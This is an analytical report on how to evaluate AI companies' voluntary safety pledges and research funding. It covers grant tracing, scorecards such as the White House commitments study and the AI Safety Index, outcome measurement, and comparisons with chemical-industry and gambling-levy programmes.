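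Searches of acknowledgements also miss some funded papers. The first and third bacterial papers don't name a funder, so the evidence linking them to the AI Safety Fund comes from the Frontier Model Forum. The novice trial thanks the Forum in its acknowledgements but declares no competing interests, so a search of those declarations alone would miss the connection. Searches can also find too much, as with the study of delusions. When a paper thanks eight funders, all eight can count it in their annual reports.

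Some of the most valuable work never becomes a paper that credits a grant. For example, SecureBio now tests models for OpenAI before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. The AI Safety Fund may deserve a little of the credit because it helped SecureBio build its expertise, but nobody can say how much.

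The funders could spare readers most of this tracing by publishing a single page that lists each grant, its outputs, the developers that used them and the projects that failed. That page would be more informative than any count of papers.

### The cost of a used output

Funding per output that someone used is a fairer measure than the number of papers, but the amounts are rarely public. The Forum hasn't published the size of SecureBio's grant for the VCT. If it was close to the average in the fund's second round, the VCT cost nearly $500,000. A harsher calculation would assume that nothing else from the first round was ever used and count the half of the fund that didn't go to the second round, about $5 million, as the cost of the VCT.

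OpenAI's Superalignment grants would need 20 used outputs to match the lower figure and two to match the higher one. Readers can't tell whether they reached either number, because nobody has published how many outputs were used. If the mental health programme produced one widely used test, it would have cost up to $2 million per used output. Five such tests would lower that to at most $400,000.

A low cost per output isn't always better, because some questions are expensive to answer. Participants in the novice trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $570,000, more than five times OpenAI's largest mental health grant of $100,000. A funder that chose projects only by cost per output would pay for more question sets and never find out whether they predict what people can do.

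### Whether someone else would have paid

A company deserves less credit for research that would have happened anyway. The VCT might have been built without the company's funding, because biosecurity was already attracting philanthropic money and AI developers needed tests like it for their own safety policies. An earlier benchmark had 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, though it didn't test the same practical skills. Still, without the AI Safety Fund, SecureBio might have finished its test later or made it smaller.

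The novice trial had two philanthropic funders besides the Forum, and those two might have covered the whole cost. The companies' cooperation would have been harder to replace than their money. Participants used leading models without the usual safety filters, which an outside researcher can't normally arrange, and staff from six AI companies helped with the study's design and operations. The Forum's network also helped the VCT. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeOverBench, the major labs share the test through the Forum. A foundation could have paid for the questions but might have struggled to persuade rival companies to use the same ones.

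Mental health research has other funders too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) had funding from the UK AI Security Institute and the Wellcome Trust, a large health charity, and Microsoft paid for one part of the study. Some of OpenAI's grantees could presumably have found similar support, but probably not all, given how many researchers applied.

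A funder could estimate its effect by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose the AI Safety Fund looked at the 20 best proposals it rejected and found that eight had gone ahead within two years with other money. It could then estimate that about 40% of the projects it funded would have happened anyway, and claim credit for the other 60%. The comparison would be imperfect, because the winning proposals were presumably somewhat better and would have attracted other funders more easily. But it would cost little, since the Forum and OpenAI already know whom they turned down.

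## Using scorecards of company commitments

Several groups publish scorecards of how well AI companies keep their promises. Looking up a company's score is quicker than tracing a single grant, which can take days. Compilers break each promise into indicators, which are narrower questions that evidence can answer, and combine the answers into a score or grade. The scores are useful for comparing what companies disclose, but money for outside research hardly affects the scores.

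### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, studying risks to society, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

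In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group discussed the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24 (80%). Apple came last with four (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

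That 17% average depends on how the researchers scored Palantir. As far as they knew, Palantir didn't develop advanced models, so it had few weights to protect. The average counts Palantir as a zero, but the detailed tables give it full marks because the commitment didn't apply, which raises the average to 23%. Companies that don't generate images or audio also received full marks for watermarking. About one in seven points on the scorecard went to companies for something that didn't apply to them.

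Small differences between companies are not reliable either. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations. If each had given out points at random at the overall rate, they would have agreed on about half, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, which is too small a difference to mean anything. Apple is at least 20 indicators behind both, and no plausible amount of disagreement between the scorers would close that gap.

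### How the study scored research

The commitment closest to a research pledge concerns risks to society. Its four indicators cover safety research, privacy, children, and whether the company gives its trust and safety team enough authority and resources. The average score was 55%.

| Score | Companies | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Google | All four |
| 75% | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | Safety research, privacy, children |
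| 50% | Anthropic | Safety research, children |
| 50% | Apple, Cohere, IBM | Safety research, privacy |
| 50% | Inflection | Trust and safety team, children |
| 50% | Palantir | Privacy, children |
| 25% | Nvidia, Scale AI | Safety research |
| 25% | Adobe, Stability AI | Children |

Twelve companies earned the point for safety research, and 11 earned the point for protecting children. Anthropic, whose founders set it up to work on AI safety, scored the same as Apple, but equal scores don't mean that the two do similar amounts of safety research.

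A company earned the safety research point if it produced research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests. There was no minimum amount. Suppose one company spends $1 million a year on safety research, another spends $1 billion, and both publish something relevant. Each gets one point. If only the company spending $1 million also publishes a paper on privacy, it scores 50% on the commitment, while the company spending $1 billion scores 25%.

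The point is also worth little in the total. OpenAI could have ended all its safety research and fallen only from 83% to 80%.

The evidence behind the 12 points varied a lot. Scale AI earned its point for a test of models' knowledge about weapons, and Nvidia for a toolkit for building safer chatbots. OpenAI earned its point for its Preparedness Framework, a policy on handling dangerous capabilities that is hardly research. Wang and colleagues mentioned money for other people's research only when discussing Google and Cohere. They did not mention the AI Safety Fund for any of its four founding companies, although the fund was more than a year old by the end of 2024.

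Grants count for even less on the children's indicator. The rules explicitly exclude funding for outside research on child sexual abuse material, and a grant to study teenagers' mental health would presumably earn nothing either. A company could earn the point by working with organisations such as Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse, or by making its AI harder to misuse for exploitation. The indicator doesn't cover what happens to children who use chatbots, so OpenAI's point has little bearing on the Raine family's lawsuit.

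The researchers also did not deduct points for conduct that worked against a commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues applied this lenient rule to every company because the White House had never defined what protecting children required.

Yes-or-no indicators leave less room for a scorer's opinion. A scale based on spending would be more informative, but the companies don't publish the safety budgets it would need.

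### When a missing document scores zero

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which staff attack their own system to find its weaknesses. It still scored zero in that category because it hadn't shown that the exercises covered the required risks. Google presumably does keep its model weights in a secure environment, but it scored zero for this because it had published nothing specific about it.

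Suppose a company has kept 24 of its 30 promises but published adequate evidence for only 16. It would score 53%, the same as a company that kept 16 and documented them all. The first company could fairly object that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required it to publish anything.

Wang and colleagues reply that these were prominent public promises and that companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. This seems reasonable for most indicators but less so for security, since a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them.

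The same rule can also make a company look better than it should. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published and excluded leaks and news reports, so a company could earn a point for an announcement and keep it even if reporting contradicted the announcement. Fortune's report on the Superalignment team's missing compute came out seven months before the study's cut-off, but it could not lower OpenAI's score.

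Two companies claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Meta counted publications about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, while Wang and colleagues counted only information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. There is some case for Meta's reading, and more precise commitments might have prevented the dispute.

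### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts in AI and its governance assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

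Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The three companies that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The letter grades for these scores can be misleading. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI scored 0.02 below that. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

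This method lets bad conduct count against a company. The experts cited the Raine case in their comments on OpenAI. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) called this a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

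Support for outside research is one of four indicators in the existential safety area, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts received evidence about mentoring, money and access to models.

| Company | Grade for existential safety | Evidence of support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | Fellowships and mentoring; usually $1,000 in credits per researcher |
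| OpenAI | D+ | Mentoring; $7.5 million for The Alignment Project; up to $1,000 in credits per researcher |
| Google DeepMind | D | Mentoring; a fund said to pay out $5 million to $15 million a year |
| Meta | F | Early access to a model for outside testers |
| xAI | F | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F | Models that anyone can download |

Support for outside researchers seems to have made some difference to the grades, but its effect on the overall score is probably small. The Future of Life Institute reports that the top three companies had no explicit safety strategy and beat the rest only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. If the experts had weighted every indicator in this area equally, raising a company's grade for outside support from an F to an A would have added 0.17 to its overall score, less than half the gap between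 Anthropic and OpenAI.

The funding listed as evidence is also incomplete. The list names OpenAI as a funder of The Alignment Project but omits Anthropic, which also funds it. It also omits the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's mental health grants. Those grants may have seemed out of place under existential safety, but no other indicator covers funding for wellbeing research.

The entry for Google DeepMind may have the opposite problem, crediting the company with a fund that doesn't exist. The fund, of up to $15 million a year, is the largest sum in the evidence, and the institute's source for it is a website that lists grants. Granted AI, another grants directory, removed its entry for a fund of nearly the same name because it couldn't confirm the fund against an official source.

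Google DeepMind and several partners announced a funding call worth up to $10 million on 11 June, eight days after the cut-off for the summer grades (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Anthropic's wellbeing grants and OpenAI's teen grants also came after the cut-off, so the grades can't be used to judge any of these pledges.

Money alone would be a poor measure, as the companies with downloadable models show. A scientist studying a model's inner workings can do far more with DeepSeek's weights than with $1,000 of credit for a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. But DeepSeek can provide the weights without funding any safety research, and someone who wants to misuse the model can download them too.

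Companies have objected to parts of the index or the claims in it. After the summer 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told The Guardian that the report had left out some of its safety work. Given the gaps above, that kind of complaint can be fair, although Google DeepMind may have benefited from an error in the 2026 edition. Anthropic defends its weaker promise to pause by arguing that acting alone could be counterproductive if competitors carried on. Z.ai and Alibaba deny US allegations, included in the index's evidence, that they have ties to China's military.

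Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, which gave companies a chance to fill gaps in the public record. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

A company could also complain that some marks depend on its politics. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company might reject the ban and still do excellent safety research.

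Changes in grades between editions also need careful interpretation. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), to an F in 2026. The drop may partly reflect a new expert on the panel and new indicators on military use and serious incidents. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much these changes affected the grade.

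### The Seoul summit commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to manage severe risks from their models. A central part of the promise was to publish a safety framework setting out which risks the company considers intolerable and what it will do about them. The Future of Life Institute's index is one of the few checks on these promises in 2026, but it covers only seven of the 16 signatories.

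Five of the seven companies had published a framework by June 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had not, two years after signing. This measure is about as clear as a scorecard can be, because anyone can check whether a document exists.

The experts also graded the content of the frameworks under four headings that the institute took from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings. These cover how a company identifies, evaluates, reduces and governs risks. None covers paying for outside research, so even a very generous grant programme would not raise a company's grades here. Companies with no framework got a little credit just for signing commitments such as these.

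### Using a score to judge a pledge

A company's total score is a poor guide to a research pledge, but the evidence behind it can save a reader a lot of work. Wang and colleagues give a reason for each of their 480 scores, usually with a source. Someone assessing Cohere's support for safety research, for example, can go straight to the entry on its research grants. The entry omits how much Cohere paid, what terms the researchers accepted and what they found, so the earlier checks are still necessary.

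It is also hard to tell from a score whether a promise changed anything. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group had only two more months to act, which can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies might have scored almost as well without signing the commitments.

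Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and open to public verification. A precise commitment includes a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show the company has met it. "Advancing AI safety research" includes neither, and almost any company with a research department could claim to do it.

A targeted commitment fits the company's business. The White House asked Palantir and OpenAI for much the same commitments, so Palantir could receive full marks for protecting models it didn't build. Research pledges could be more specific to each company. For example, Nvidia is well placed to provide computing power, and OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT.

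To help the public verify a commitment, Wang and colleagues suggest that the company publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what it did and whether it would have done the same anyway. They praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, but note that the page doesn't prove Anthropic has met them.

On that schedule, OpenAI's first report on its teen grants would be due in March 2027. If the report listed the recipients, the sums paid and any limits on publication, a scorecard could have a separate indicator for each, and OpenAI could no longer earn full marks just by announcing the programme.

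## Judging whether safety outcomes changed

Scorecards mostly record what companies publish, so a company could score well while its chatbot's answers became more dangerous. To show that a research pledge made anyone safer, evaluators need a measured outcome, such as the share of replies to suicidal users that are unsafe. They also need a comparison group that suggests what would have happened without the pledge, and an account of what else changed at the same time.

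### An invented example

Suppose a grant pays for a new test of how chatbots reply to people in crisis. One company, Alder, adopts the test and fixes the failures it finds, while a competitor, Birch, never uses it. Both companies and their numbers are invented.

| Company | Unsafe crisis replies before | Unsafe crisis replies after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which adopts the test | 12% | 5% | −7 points |
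| Birch, which does not | 11% | 7% | −4 points |
| Estimated effect of adopting the test | | | −3 points |

Alder's rate of unsafe replies fell by 58%, from 12% to 5%. Birch's rate fell by four percentage points without the test, and Alder's might have done the same. Subtracting Birch's change from Alder's leaves three points that the test may explain. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that without the test Alder's rate would also have fallen by four points, to 8%.

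The estimate could still be wrong for several reasons:

- If each percentage comes from 1,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of half a point in unsafe replies to a decrease of 6.5 points. It would take about 1,350 conversations per percentage to rule out zero, and then only just.
- No number of conversations makes up for having only two companies. Birch may simply have had a bad year.
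- Alder may already have been improving faster than Birch. Several earlier measurements of both companies would help to show this.
- Perhaps Alder would have matched Birch's 36% proportional fall, not its four points. In that case the effect is 2.6 points.
- Alder may have trained its model on the test's own questions, so the scoring has to use conversations Alder has never seen.
- Birch's staff may have read about the test and fixed the same problems. The comparison would then understate what the test achieved.
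- Distressed users may have moved from one chatbot to the other, which would change the mix of conversations at both.

Even a perfect estimate would give only the effect of the test. The pledge's effect could be smaller, because someone else might have paid for the same test. If there was a 40% chance of that, the pledge's expected effect is 60% of the test's, or 1.8 points.

Safer chatbot replies also don't guarantee that users come to less harm. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so detecting a 10% fall would require following two groups of more than 10 million people each for a year. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI doesn't have their death records. A realistic study would have to count something more common, such as calls to a helpline or hospital visits for self-harm.

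Research on catastrophic risk is harder to judge, because there are no past catastrophes to count. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures how well a model answers virology questions, not how many attacks it enables. It may be best to track an indirect measure, such as how many hours a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards.

None of the AI research described in earlier sections includes a comparison like the one between Alder and Birch. The most detailed outcome figures come from OpenAI, and they don't include another company for comparison.

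### OpenAI's changes to sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results.

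| Type of conversation | Replies that passed OpenAI's automated test, before and after | Estimated fall in failing replies in actual use | Fall in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | About 80% | 42% |

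The improvement looks real, since all three kinds of measurement show one, but its size is less certain. In the psychosis and mania test, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in actual use, and the clinicians found a 39% drop. These figures aren't fully comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies.

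OpenAI defined a good reply, trained the model to give such replies and then measured whether it did. That is a normal way to build a product, but outsiders can't rerun the measurement. OpenAI warns that it chose unusually difficult conversations for the tests and that later figures may not be comparable with these because its methods will change.

The December 2025 mental health grants can't have caused any of this improvement, because OpenAI announced them two months after the update. Someone who compared ChatGPT in summer 2025 with ChatGPT in late 2026 could easily credit the grants with work that OpenAI's own staff and advisers had already done. The update also supports the companies' argument that in-house work matters more than grants, because within weeks it changed the replies people received.

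The timing of OpenAI's work is harder to explain. On 2 September, soon after the Raine family sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days, including sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. OpenAI wrote that the work was already under way. The lawsuit may still have sped it up, but only internal documents could show by how much.

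Comparing two companies removes the effect of lawsuits only if both face similar ones. Laws are easier to account for because they often apply to every company. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it affected Alder and Birch equally, subtracting one company's change from the other's would remove its effect. If a law covered only Alder, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the test.

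Better models are another possible cause. A newer model may handle a crisis better just because it follows long conversations more accurately. That is a reason to prefer OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-5 to its comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which also includes any general progress between the two models. In-house safety work also continues, and in May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that only become clear over time.

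When a grantee delivers a useful test, OpenAI could separate these causes by training two copies of the same model, using the test's findings in only one, and having independent clinicians score both without knowing which is which. It could also release the improved copy to a random tenth of users a week before everyone else. A delay that short would be easier to defend than withholding a safeguard for months.

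### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have run voluntary programmes long enough for economists to evaluate them. These evaluations can help show whether voluntary promises produce measurable results without enforcement, but they are an imperfect guide to AI grants because most of the programmes asked companies to change their own conduct, not to fund research.

In 1989 the main US chemical trade association created a program called Responsible Care, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes set no targets for cutting pollution. Members assessed themselves, and the association had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

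*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) evaluated the programme using emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted emissions by each chemical's toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the programme probably hadn't helped and were cautious about saying it had done harm.

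The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so a report covering only members could have made Responsible Care look very successful. But after 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. One possible explanation is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme affected non-members too, which makes them a flawed comparison group, just as Birch would be if its staff had read about Alder's test.

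Chemical companies with worse emissions for their sector were more likely to join the programme, which could mean they wanted either help or protection from criticism. The industry did get some protection, since Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began.

Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Members' plants had serious accidents more often than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, presumably because the more dangerous plants tended to join. After adjusting for this, they estimated that members had 1.3 accidents per 100 plants with the programme and would have had 4.3 without it, a 69% reduction.

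That estimate is shaky because it is significant only at the 10% level and implies that, without Responsible Care, members' plants would have been nearly four times as accident-prone as everyone else's. Matching similar plants gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Still, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a sensible explanation for why accidents might fall when pollution didn't. Preventing accidents saves a company money on lawsuits and insurance, and much of it takes only managers' attention. Cutting pollution often takes expensive equipment and may earn nothing.

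If the same logic holds for chatbots, voluntary effort should reduce unsafe crisis replies more than emotional reliance. A bad crisis reply can lead to a lawsuit, while a user who relies heavily on a chatbot may be a loyal customer. OpenAI's figures don't fit this prediction, since its estimated improvement in actual use was largest for emotional reliance. But those figures measure how the model replies, not how much time people spend with it.

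### The 33/50 programme and Ohio's invitations

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. National releases reached the 50% target in 1994. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme existed, and an international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals.

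Economists still disagree about what the programme achieved. Innes and Sam studied 319 companies in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008) and credited participation with cuts of more than 45% of the participants' 1990 emissions, most of them in the first year. Vidovic and Khanna compared facilities whose parent companies had all joined in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011). Releases fell by 46.3% at the 126 facilities that made their own commitment and by 42.8% at the 1,908 that did not. After adjusting for other differences, Vidovic and Khanna found no significant effect.

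The two results may be answers to different questions. If a chief executive joined 33/50 and ordered every plant to cut its emissions, a comparison between plants of the same company would miss the effect. Bi and Khanna (2012) also used facility data but found that participants cut releases significantly faster, though the effect shrank in some of their analyses. 33/50 may have helped, but probably by much less than the fall in total emissions.

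In 2007, Ohio invited 100 of its biggest polluters to set their own targets for toxic emissions. Forty-four accepted, as did nine companies that hadn't been invited. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) found that emissions fell significantly at the invited facilities, whether or not they joined. The invitation may have mattered more than the pledge because it showed companies that the regulator was watching. If AI companies respond in the same way, comparing those that make pledges with those that don't could miss the effect of the scrutiny they all face.

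Griffiths and colleagues also review programmes with disappointing results. Participants in Climate Wise, a federal programme on greenhouse gases, improved for a year or two and then lost their lead. Evaluators who find an early success in AI should therefore measure it again two years later.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has tried both voluntary and compulsory funding for research on a harmful product. Gambling operators once had to contribute to research, education and treatment as a condition of their licences, but their regulator, the Gambling Commission, let them choose the amount. Some paid "as little as £1", according to Drink and Drugs News' *Government confirms compulsory levy for gambling operators*. Much of the money went through GambleAware, a charity that funded researchers and support services.

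A compulsory levy replaced this system on 6 April 2025. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025). That was more than double the roughly £50 million donated voluntarily in 2023–24, and about £20 million more than the government had forecast. Half of the levy goes to treatment led by the National Health Service.

The government said it made the change mainly to raise more money and to make the funding "independent and sustainable", which ministers said the levy would achieve for the first time. Under the old system, a company that disliked the research could give less the following year, whereas the amount it owes under the levy doesn't depend on what the researchers find.

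The early results are only about money, and researchers will need several years to learn whether fewer people develop gambling problems. They will face the same difficulty in ruling out other causes, because the government also limited stakes on online slot machines at around the same time. One drawback of the change was that other bodies had to take over the work of GambleAware, which announced that it would close by the end of March 2026, as Focus Gaming News reported in *GambleAware to cease operations due to new UK gambling levy*.

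A similar levy on AI companies would raise far more than their current grants provide. Online gambling operators pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. At 1.1% of revenue, OpenAI would have owed about $110 million for the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly seven times its cash pledges for outside safety and wellbeing research in the whole year.

### What separated the programmes that worked

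The table covers the programmes that economists measured. The middle column lists what a poor performer had to fear.

| Programme | Pressure on poor performers | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution | Embarrassment in front of other members | No faster improvement than at other companies, and possibly slower |
| Responsible Care, accidents | Lawsuits and insurance costs | Fewer accidents, perhaps by as much as 69% |
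| Responsible Care after 2005 | Failing an outside certifier's check | No detectable change in pollution or accidents |
| 33/50 | Possibly more inspections | Between no effect and a 45% cut |
| Ohio's invitations | Attention from the state regulator | Cuts at invited facilities, whether or not they joined |

Critics of AI pledges most often ask for outside verification, but Responsible Care shows the risk of relying on it alone. The programme began requiring certification by outsiders in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.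 A likely reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking whether they reduce harm. An audit of an AI company's grants could fail in the same way if it checked only that the money arrived.

Verification seems to work better when a bad result has consequences. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that judged the institute highly successful. The institute twice sent its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, and one of those cases ended with an order to shut down. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King lists impartial evaluation as a mark of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

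A handful of companies build the most advanced AI models and each can watch the others, which is a helpful similarity to the nuclear industry. But regulation protected nuclear companies from much of the competition that AI companies face, so they could share safety lessons without worrying that a rival would take their customers in the meantime.

The bigger difference is that AI companies have no general duty to publish how often their chatbots give unsafe replies, whereas US law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases and serious accidents, whether or not they joined a programme. Those reports allowed economists to evaluate all the programmes in the table. Without such a duty, an AI company can choose the test, the date and the comparison, and nobody can check whether its competitors improved just as much. Requiring every large chatbot company to report results on the same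 hidden set of crisis conversations would probably improve evaluation more than any single grant.

### Whether voluntary funding delays regulation

Evidence from voluntary environmental programmes offers some support for the critics' charge that voluntary funding gives politicians a reason to wait. Innes and Sam found that joining 33/50 led to 37% fewer inspections by 1995, although the EPA had said it would not reward participants with fewer inspections. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned safety inspections than other companies. Inspecting members less may have been a reasonable use of inspectors' time if they really had fewer accidents, but when a programme's benefits are in doubt, it looks more like a reward for joining.

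The gambling levy is a closer example of a delay in passing a new law than fewer inspections under an existing one. Parliament gave ministers the power to impose the levy in the Gambling Act 2005, and they waited 20 years to use it. The donations probably made waiting easier, since without them there would have been an obvious funding gap. But lobbying, changes of government and other priorities could also explain much of the delay.

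The main argument for voluntary funding is speed. The government consulted on the details of the gambling levy in late 2023, and the money only began to arrive in 2025. OpenAI notified the winners of its mental health grants within two months of opening applications. Before the levy, donations also paid for treatment that people with gambling problems needed at the time. Shutting those services to pressure ministers into passing a better law would have been cruel.

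Funded research can also help regulators write the law. A rule that chatbots must respond safely to people in crisis is hard to enforce until someone has defined a safe response and built a test for it. But the research helps only if regulators get the tests and the results. A study that stays inside the company, or whose findings favour the sponsor, could make the law worse.

The invented example can show why the disagreement depends on how soon a law would have arrived without the grant. Suppose the grant-funded test cuts unsafe replies by 1.8 points as soon as Alder adopts it, a law would cut them by five points with or without the test, and the grant delays the law by one year. Users lose 3.2 points of protection during the year of delay, but they gain 1.8 points in every year before the law would have arrived. The grant therefore does more good than harm only if the law was more than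 about 21 months away, and it does net harm if the law was due in six months.

So the objection is stronger the closer a government is to passing a law. It also applies more to codes of conduct than to research grants, because a company that has signed a code can say it already follows the rules a law would impose, while one that has funded research can only ask legislators to wait for the results. That argument is weaker if the company has agreed to publish the results by a fixed date.
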